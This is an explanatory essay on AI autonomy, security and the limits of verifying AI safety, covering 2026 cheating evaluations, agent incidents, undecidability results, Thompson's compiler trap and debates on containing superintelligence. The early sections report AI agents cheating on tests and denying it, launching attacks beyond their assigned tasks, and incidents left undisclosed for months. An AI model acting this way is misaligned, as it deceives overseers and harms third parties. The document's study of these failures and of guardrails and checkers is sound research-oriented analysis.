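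GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and it cheated least. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model in the test cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results contradict the idea that more capable models must be less obedient. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

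We can learn less about autonomy from the tracker, because Gray Swan compared models without varying how much freedom each one had. The results do show that agents doing the same tasks can behave very differently, so the amount of cheating does not depend on freedom alone. How developers trained the agents presumably matters a great deal. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for other organisations to repeat the public tests.

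The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made attacks outside its assigned task more often than two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. The newer model behaved worse in this test, whereas newer models generally did better in Gray Swan's. Conduct does not seem to consistently improve or worsen as models become more capable, and it may depend on the kind of work.

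Instructions can reduce cheating by AI models, but they don't eliminate it. For *Every Model Cheats*, Michael Kouremetis (2026) of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

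Cheating also distorts the figures supervisors rely on. When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% honestly. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would think the agents were much better than they were, and might give them more autonomy. Asking the agents whether they cheated may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

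Better conduct makes a machine safer overall, but it also makes the remaining failures harder for people to catch. The operators Bainbridge described likewise struggled most with systems that hardly ever failed. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of 10,000 tasks still cheats 80 times, and a supervisor who has seen 100 honest results in a row may have stopped checking. If the agent cheated in 60% of tasks, the supervisor would soon notice and stop using it.

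### Incidents outside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

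OpenAI began to publish more. Later in September it released reports of six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the four as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

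These cases prove that OpenAI did not have full control of its agents in 2026. Estimating how likely an agent is to misbehave would also require the total number of tasks that OpenAI's agents carried out. The cases don't show whether the problem is growing, because OpenAI changed its disclosure rules in September, which could have increased the number of published cases even if the agents were behaving no worse. The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), but its first reports under the new framework covered only six incidents.

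Incident reports are also poor evidence about the effect of autonomy, since nobody ran the same tasks with less autonomous agents for comparison. They are better evidence about delay. In Aguirre's example, the slow chief executive loses control because her company can do 17 days of work while she sleeps. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose its two critical incidents. A delay that long probably has more to do with how a company checks and reports its agents' work than with how fast the agents act. OpenAI could shorten such delays without making its agents less autonomous, by checking their actions sooner and warning the people affected as soon as it finds a problem.

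## Can any computer system be fully secure?

People who cannot rely on a machine to behave well can confine it by limiting which files, accounts and networks it can reach. These limits are only as secure as the computers that enforce them. Security engineers often say that no system is perfectly secure. This could mean that a theorem rules out perfect security, that it would cost too much, or only that nobody has achieved it yet. The theorems people usually cite prove less than the saying suggests, and perfect security is provably possible for one narrow task.

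### Who can get at a file

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether one can tell in advance if an untrusted person could ever gain access to a file. They describe a computer's protection system as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has to the file, such as reading, writing or owning it. Commands check whether the table contains certain rights and, if so, change it by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying users or files.

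Suppose Sam owns a file and is about to let Joe read it. Sam wants to know whether any later series of commands could let someone he doesn't trust read it too. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, which means no single procedure can answer it correctly for every protection system and every starting table of access rights.

Their proof makes the table work like a computer. The mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues let each row of the table stand for one square of the tape. One right records the symbol on the square, and another marks the machine's position and current state. They wrote commands that change the rights exactly as the machine would change its tape, so that a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure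 that could always predict the leak could also predict whether any program will reach its final state, and no procedure can do that.

Harrison and colleagues said this result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because they only need to consider individual systems or restricted kinds. For example, if each command makes just one change to the table, a program can always work out whether a right could leak, although Harrison and colleagues thought such systems too simple to be of much use. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, one in its treatment of these simple systems, and supplied a corrected proof. Neither error concerns the main theorem. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security a program can check in time proportional to the system's size.

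Real computers have limited memory and can hold only a limited number of users and files. This makes the question decidable in principle, but still hard to answer. With 100 users, 1,000 files and four kinds of right, the table has 400,000 entries, each present or absent, so the number of possible tables has more than 120,000 digits. A clever procedure doesn't have to examine them all, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

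The theorem limits what people can find out about protection systems in general, but it does not imply that every system leaks. If a system has no command that adds a right, it is easy to see that no right can leak.

### A program that contradicts its detector

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result about programs that spread. Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose someone claims to have a detector that examines any program and always says correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

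- If the detector says "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If the detector says "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is one.

The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist. This contradiction resembles Yampolskiy's paradox of the order "Disobey!", which nobody can obey, but it is a more serious problem because anyone with a copy of the detector could write the contradictory program. Rice's theorem extends the same limit to almost every question about what programs do.

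The argument rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector that calls every program a virus never misses one, and an owner who refused to run anything it flagged would be safe from viruses but have a useless computer. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. He also pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and that any particular detector can be evaded by some virus.

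Another approach is to stop viruses from spreading without trying to recognise them. If users share no programs or data, a virus cannot pass from one to another. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy in 1987 that was provably safe against viruses, but that people who wanted to benefit from each other's work would not accept it.

Cohen also tested viruses on real computers with the administrators' permission. In five attacks on a Unix system, his virus gained full rights in under an hour every time, and in under 30 minutes on average. He chose not to exploit software bugs, and the virus worked without them because each infected program ran with the permissions of whoever started it.

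In another experiment, Cohen used a computer that followed the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules that stops secrets from passing from a higher security level to a lower one. His virus spread from a lower level to a higher one, which the rules allow. The computer enforced the rules correctly, but they did not protect programs from being changed.

### Trusting the tools

Inspecting a program does not guarantee security, even if the inspector makes no mistakes. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how someone can hide a trap in this translation, using as its example the compiler for Unix, which Ken Thompson helped create.

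Thompson first changed the Unix compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But the compiler also translated its own source code, so he added a second change that made it put both changes back whenever it translated a new version of itself. He translated the altered source code once, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source code.

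After that, the source code of both programs looked innocent, but every new compiler and login program still contained the trap. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that someone could hide a similar trap in other tools that handle programs, or even in the instructions built into a processor, where it would be harder to find.

People can make such a trap much harder to hide. Cohen proposed writing a new compiler and login program so different from the originals that the trap would not recognise them. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler developed a test that uses a second compiler from an independent source. An inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then translates the same source code again with the resulting program. If the suspect compiler came from that source code,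 the final version should match the suspect compiler exactly.

Wheeler's test fails if both compilers contain the same trap, so the inspector still has to trust that they don't. But an attacker now has to corrupt two compilers, made by different people, instead of one. Thompson was right that reading source code is not enough, but people can still have reason to trust one system more than another.

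### One bug against a million

A system that people could secure in principle may still cost too much to secure. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy, an attacker, can test the program for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who defends it, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

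With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000. Yet these are only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include Paddy's bug is also about 1%. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that Brian has found a particular bug is

1 − e^(−*t*/1,000,000,000)

Anderson says that Brian, the defender, finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of having found the same bug as Paddy, the attacker. Those figures would require 100 million hours of testing a year, but Anderson assumes Brian has only 10 million. With that much testing, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs and have about a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. A 90% chance would take 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years.

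Anderson discusses several ways to improve the defender's chances. They reduce the number of bugs that are useful to Paddy, which increases the time he needs to find one:

| Assumption | Bugs Paddy can use | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Every bug is useful | 1,000,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Only 1% of bugs affect security | 10,000 | 100,000 hours |
| A better compiler removes half of those | 5,000 | 200,000 hours |
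| The part that enforces security is small and has only ten bugs | 10 | 100 million hours |

A government or a large criminal group could afford 100 people who each work as much as Paddy, and together they could put in 100,000 hours in a year. Putting in 100 million hours would take 100,000 such people. Making the critical part small is therefore by far the most effective of these measures, and researchers who build formally verified operating systems take this approach. Anderson doubted that software companies would do it, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers to other platforms.

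This argument is about cost, so its conclusion depends on the amounts involved and on who pays for failures. Anderson reports that when American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Some insecurity therefore comes from decisions that legislators could change.

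### A cipher that nobody can break

People can send secret messages with perfect security by using a cipher called the one-time pad, as Claude Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The sender and receiver share a secret key, a list of random numbers from 0 to 25 with one for each letter of the message. The sender moves each letter forward through the alphabet by the next number on the list, returning to A after Z. The receiver moves each letter back by the same number, and both destroy the list.

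For example, an investor who sends her broker the word HOLD with the key 12, 3, 20, 9 transmits TRFM. A spy who intercepts TRFM could try all 456,976 possible keys. But the key 1, 13, 20, 1 turns TRFM into SELL, and for every other four-letter message there is also exactly one key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely, so the spy learns nothing about which message the investor sent. In symbols, for any message *m* and encrypted text *c*,

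P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

which means that seeing *c* does not change the probability of *m*. A faster computer would not help, because the information the spy needs is not in the encrypted text.

The proof assumes that the numbers are truly random, known to nobody else and never reused. Shannon also proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. To send a long document, the investor therefore has to give her broker an equally long key in advance by some other secure route. Because this is so inconvenient, most people use ciphers with short keys, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could break.

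Attackers have read one-time pad messages, but this doesn't refute Shannon's proof, which assumes that each pad is used only once. In the 1940s a Soviet supplier produced some pads twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read some of the messages. The cipher also doesn't show whether someone has changed a message. If the spy guesses that the message is HOLD and can alter it in transit, she can replace TRFM with EHFU, which the broker will decode as SELL. To detect this, the investor and broker need something like the secret-key code that Lin and colleagues' Alice and Bob use to check their messages.

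Perfect security is therefore possible relative to a threat model, which is a stated list of what an attacker can do. The one-time pad is perfectly secure against a spy who can only listen. But attackers can also do things that are not on the list, such as altering the message, stealing the key or bribing the broker. Similarly, Cohen's virus could change programs on a computer whose rules protected only the secrecy of data.

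The saying that nothing is perfectly secure is thus false for some precisely defined tasks. No theorem proves it for a whole computer system in daily use, but experience consistently supports it, and Anderson's calculation explains why. Nobody has written a threat model that covers everything a real attacker might do, from bribing a cleaner to exploiting a processor flaw, and people who try to confine a capable AI system face the same difficulty.

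### Gödel's theorem and AI guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, believes that there is a theorem for AI. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which requests, or prompts, an AI system will act on. He concludes that some prompts will get past any guardrails and obtain forbidden information. His main theorem is that for any checker *C* there is a truth *T* that *C* cannot confirm, whatever proof *p* anyone gives it:

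*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Vassilev takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It is well established as a statement about checkers and truths in general, but Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no attacker through. Nobody would want an AI system that answers nothing, but this guardrail is still a counterexample, because Vassilev's conclusion is supposed to hold for all guardrails.

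The mistake is about the meaning of *T*. In the proof, *T* states that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits. Suppose *n* is a million. Someone could write a short program that searches all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it finds a proof of *T* for some prompt, then prints that prompt. This program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. So no valid proof of *T* exists for any forbidden prompt, even though *T* is true of infinitely many of them.

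That reasoning is sound, but *T* concerns the length of programs that print the prompt, not whether the prompt is forbidden. A filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that prints it. The search program must already have a way to identify the forbidden prompts, because it goes through them one by one. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy rejects and blocks, so by his definition none of them gets through.

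Vassilev offers another version for real AI systems, which limit the length of prompts. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. He is right that nobody has the resources to test every prompt, but that is a practical limit. Part of this proof also covers the case where *T* is false, and counts *T*'s lack of a proof as a success. The theorem requires a *true* statement that has no proof, so this case doesn't support it, since false statements should have no proof anyway.

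He also argues that a finite set of rules cannot keep up with the limitless ways of phrasing a request. But one rule can cover infinitely many prompts. For example, a filter could reject any prompt containing the word "explosive", though it would also block legitimate questions from mining engineers and miss requests that avoided the word.

It is difficult to block harmful requests while answering legitimate ones. In one of Vassilev's examples, which explains this better than his theorem, a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three send the same words, a filter that sees only those words has to treat them alike, so it will either refuse two honest people or help a thief. However intelligent the filter is, it cannot always judge the sender's purpose correctly from the words alone. A bank could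 do better by checking who is asking and giving the filter that information.

Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails and update their rules to block them. This is good advice whether or not the theorem applies. He also cites a 2025 competition by Zou and colleagues in which most individual attacks on AI agents failed, but people who kept trying got nearly every agent to break its rules. This is strong evidence that guardrails at the time could not withstand a persistent attacker.

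### Attack and defence in 2026

In December 2026 AISI reported testing AI models against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had a threat model, had passed a security design review, and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

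The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That lowers the cost of an attack, since Anderson's Paddy had to work for a year to find a single bug. The test shows that a professional review can miss routes that a machine finds in hours. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, so the test doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

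AI models still failed against some targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping people do both faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month.

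Anderson's figures suggest that faster testing with AI could give attackers a short period of great opportunity but leave a program much more secure, at least in a simplified model where defenders repair each bug as soon as they find it and nobody adds new ones. Brian tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy, so Paddy has about one chance in 10,000 of finding any given bug first. With a million bugs, he would be first to about 100 of them, spread over several centuries. If AI let both of them test 1,000 times as much, Paddy would still be first to about 100 bugs, but he would find nearly all of them within a few months, and hardly any would be left after that.

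In practice, repairs take time to reach the computers that need them, and developers keep writing new code. The NCSC's Dave Chismon also argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from an AI agent's mistakes. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network could interrupt patients' treatment.

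Until the autumn, software companies were issuing security fixes at record rates, and officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using AI to exploit them faster and more cheaply, so organisations could have prevented many of these attacks with basic precautions they already knew about.

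## Can safety be proved for every program?

Testing shows how a program behaved in the cases someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every case. But no automatic checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever do harm, for reasons that go back to a theorem Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. With such a checker, people could run only the programs that passed, however capable or autonomous they were. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, and much of the disagreement is about whether this is enough.

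### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that only prints "hello" obviously finishes, but other cases are much harder to judge. Suppose a program tries positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and whole numbers *n* above 2, one combination after another, and stops if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Fermat's last theorem implies that it will never stop, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Running the program would not have settled the question, because a program that hasn't stopped yet may still stop later.

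The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing's work showed that there is no such procedure. The usual modern proof has four steps:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that is always right about whether programs stop.
2. Use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
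3. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "never stops", Contrary stops.
4. Give Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is "never stops", it stops.

The checker is wrong either way, so it is not perfect. Cohen's proof about virus detectors uses the same trick. A different checker may still classify Contrary correctly, just as a different detector may recognize Cohen's viruses.

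Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. It is therefore undecidable whether a program ever prints the letter X, and so is Nayebi's question of whether an altered agent will stay corrigible. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, because that depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

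Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a short proof. Let Q be a program that has the property, and suppose that a program that runs for ever without producing anything lacks it. To find out whether some program T stops, we can write a new program that first runs T and then behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if T stops, but lacks it if T never stops, because it never reaches Q. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program that runs for ever without producing anything has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it. This is the case for safety, because a program that runs for ever and does nothing harms nobody.

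### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to superintelligence. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that determines whether a program R will harm people when it receives data D about the state of the world. A controller would block R if the answer was yes and let it run if the answer was no. To show that the checker cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which does two things:

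1. It runs a program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world.
2. It then harms people.

Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm only if T stops:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I

Anyone who had the Harm checker could use it to solve the halting problem, so nobody can have it.

This proves that no checker works for all programs, but people may only want to check the AI they have built. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore also assume that a superintelligence can run any program and can do at least one harmful thing. Some data could then lead it to run T and do harm once T finishes, so no checker can be correct in every situation, even for this one system.

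*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, rejects the proof's assumption that a superintelligent AI can run any program. It argues that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very intelligent system would have little need to. The proof also requires more than the ability to run any program, because whether the system does harm must depend on the result of an arbitrary calculation. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but we can know that it will never send an email without a network connection, and we don't have to solve the halting problem to know this.

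*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws an even broader conclusion from Turing's and Gödel's theorems, that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Some questions about such models may well be undecidable, but others can be easy. A programmer can prove that her chess program makes only legal moves, even if it plays far better than she does and she can't predict its moves.

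Alfonseca and colleagues also use "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard it is to judge even tiny programs. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. The record holder with five states stops after 47,176,870 steps. When the journal version of their paper was published (Alfonseca et al., 2021), about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration finished the proof in 2024. No single method can decide which machines stop at every size, but people can still settle particular cases.

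Unlike the 2016 paper, the journal version concedes that approximate solutions are possible, and that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But wrongly approving something harmful is usually worse than wrongly refusing something harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the controller avoids both errors, so a controller that blocks every harmful action but sometimes blocks a harmless one too does not count as containing the machine, though most people would probably say that it does.

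### A checker that refuses what it cannot prove

Computer scientists call a checker *sound* if every program it approves is safe, and *complete* if it approves every safe program. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker can be both sound and complete for all programs, but a checker can still be sound if it rejects every program it cannot prove safe.

Suppose a shop's software may pay out at most $100 a day. Its programmers write programs with two lines:

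- If today is a weekday, pay *A*.
- If today is a Saturday or Sunday, pay *B*.

*A* and *B* can each be any multiple of $10 from $10 to $120, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 possible programs. Only one line applies each day, so a program is safe if neither amount is more than $100. That makes 100 programs safe and 44 unsafe.

A simple checker could add up all the payments in a program, ignore the conditions, and approve the program if the total is at most $100. This checker is sound, because a program like this can never pay more than the sum of its payments. But it rejects a program that pays $60 on weekdays and $60 at weekends, because the total is $120. A better checker could detect that the two conditions never hold on the same day and count only the larger payment.

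| Checker | Unsafe programs approved (of 44) | Safe programs refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 44 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |
| Adds up all payments | 0 | 55 |
| Considers only the larger payment | 0 | 0 |

The better checker is perfect for these 144 programs, but no sound checker is perfect for all programs. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and pays $200 if it finds one. The program is safe, but a checker could not establish this without a proof of the theorem. A program that runs T and then pays $200 is another version of HaltHarm, so any sound checker will refuse some safe programs, however much programmers improve it.

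When the simple checker refuses 55 of 100 safe programs, the programmers can rewrite those 55 by replacing the two payments with a single line that pays today's amount or $100, whichever is smaller. The checker would count this line as at most $100 and approve all 55 programs. They would still pay what they did before, so the shop would lose only its programmers' time.

Some programming languages already work like this. The forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* mentions Idris and Coq, whose rules constrain every program written in them. Coq, for example, accepts a function only if it can prove that the function will finish, so it rejects some that would finish.

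Programmers can also attach a proof to a program, so that the checker only has to verify each step. Finding a proof may take centuries, as it did for Fermat's last theorem, but verifying a fully detailed one is routine. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if developers required an AI to supply such proofs before acting, the AI could not take a safe action whose proof was too complicated for the checker.

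That could be a serious drawback, because refusing an action protects people only if doing nothing is safe. A refused payment can usually wait until tomorrow, but an aircraft's autopilot has to act every second.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that developers should build AI from parts already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This still allows infinitely many systems. They also want a guarantee that every system will stop.

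A typical neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, satisfies this condition each time it runs, because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations. Its input also has a limited length, so in principle someone could try every possible input. But even 100 bits of input, about 12 characters of text, can take 2¹⁰⁰ values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

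In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) suggest an easier method, in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The only thing developers then have to prove about the network is that it stops. However, the guarantee depends on how well the judge identifies unacceptable outputs, and Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

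Loops can break the guarantee. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent adds another loop, because it acts, observes the result and runs the model again. This loop may never stop either. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another problem is that a judge that examines outputs one at a time may miss harm that builds up over many of them. In the shop, for example, ten payments of $100 would each pass a judge that did not keep a daily total.

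They also claim that if people can determine whether a system stops, they can determine its other properties, though perhaps not quickly. This is true if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps, but a guarantee that the system always stops is not enough. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run T for *n* steps and pay $200 if T has stopped by then. This program stops for every *n*, but some *n* will trigger the payment only if T eventually stops, so whether the program is safe is still undecidable. A limit of, say, a million steps would remove the problem, because the program could read only a limited amount of input, leaving a finite number of cases to check.

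Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not by itself make an AI safe. An agent could do serious harm in its first minute and still halt on schedule.

### Finite computers

As with Harrison and colleagues' tables of access rights, the halting problem is decidable in principle when memory is limited. If a program takes no outside input, a checker could follow it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will repeat forever. But a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

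Gumbau Mezquita, of the University Jaume I in Spain, argues that universal checking remains impossible in principle even when hardware is limited. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. One such structure is a table that records the contents of each memory cell at each moment of a computation. A logician can write a statement that is true only of tables in which T runs correctly until it stops. A finite table that fits this statement exists if and only if T stops, so a procedure that could always tell whether a fitting table exists would solve the halting problem.

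The theorem is correct, but "all finite structures" includes computers of every finite size. A developer who wants to check one computer, or every computer up to a certain size, has a finite number of cases. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single system, but adds that the work may still be hopeless. He compares it to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to examine one by one. The obstacle for real hardware is therefore the amount of work, which a good proof can reduce enormously. For example, the proof that the simple checker is sound covers computers of any size without anyone having to examine individual memory states.

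Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort impossibility theorems into five kinds by cause: limits on deduction, limits on learning from finite data, things that look the same from the outside, trade-offs between goals, and problems that need too much time or memory. They class Rice's theorem and Alfonseca and colleagues' result as limits on deduction. Checking 2^1,000,000 memory states is impossible because it would take too long. Faster methods might help with that, but they cannot overcome a limit on deduction.

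Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can prove with 100% certainty that a system is safe, although probabilistic guarantees are possible. The limits on deduction alone do not justify this conclusion, because people can still prove that a particular program never pays more than $100. Their stronger reason is that programs run in a physical world whose basic laws nobody fully knows. They also found that some impossibility theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions.

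### Programs that rewrite themselves

An AI might also change its own code, and a proof about the earlier version would then no longer apply. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the modification will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

He infers that even if people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. But this inference fails in his own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification makes it answer only when the input is 0. The modification makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can be certain that the next one won't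 be. No algorithm can determine, however, whether the original program was safe.

A more limited claim holds for a harmless program that is about to replace itself with HaltHarm. The new version will be safe only if T never stops, so no algorithm can judge every such replacement correctly in advance. However, developers could let a system change itself only when it has a proof that the new version is safe.

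For example, the shop's software could propose new versions of itself to a fixed, sound checker. If the original version is safe and every replacement has to pass the checker, all later versions will be safe. The software could then go on changing for ever, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion. This works only if no version can alter or bypass the checker and the software waits for each result. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, if a new version starts work before the check is complete, nobody knows in the meantime whether it is safe. The shop would also lose any safe improvement that the checker could not prove safe.

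Approving a successor is harder if the successor also makes its decisions by proving things. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider describes a hypothetical AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It has to design a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0. Suppose both use the same axioms. The older version cannot predict everything its successor will do, so it would need a general argument that the successor acts only on proofs and that whatever these axioms prove is true.

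A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this argument. If the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, they must already prove S itself. In symbols, where □S means that S is provable from the axioms and ⊢ means that the axioms prove what follows,

if ⊢ (□S → S), then ⊢ S

Axioms that could prove all their own theorems true would have to prove that 0 = 1, so they would be useless. Deep Thought 1.0 therefore cannot approve its successor by proving that their shared axioms are reliable.

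Haider takes this to mean that trying to prove a more powerful system reliable within a less powerful one leads to contradictions. But "powerful" can mean having strong axioms or performing tasks well, and Löb's theorem concerns only the strength of axioms. A simple checker can verify a proof about a much more capable program, such as a strong chess program. The shop's checker avoids the problem because it only has to establish how much each new version can pay. Its builders have to decide for themselves whether to trust its axioms.

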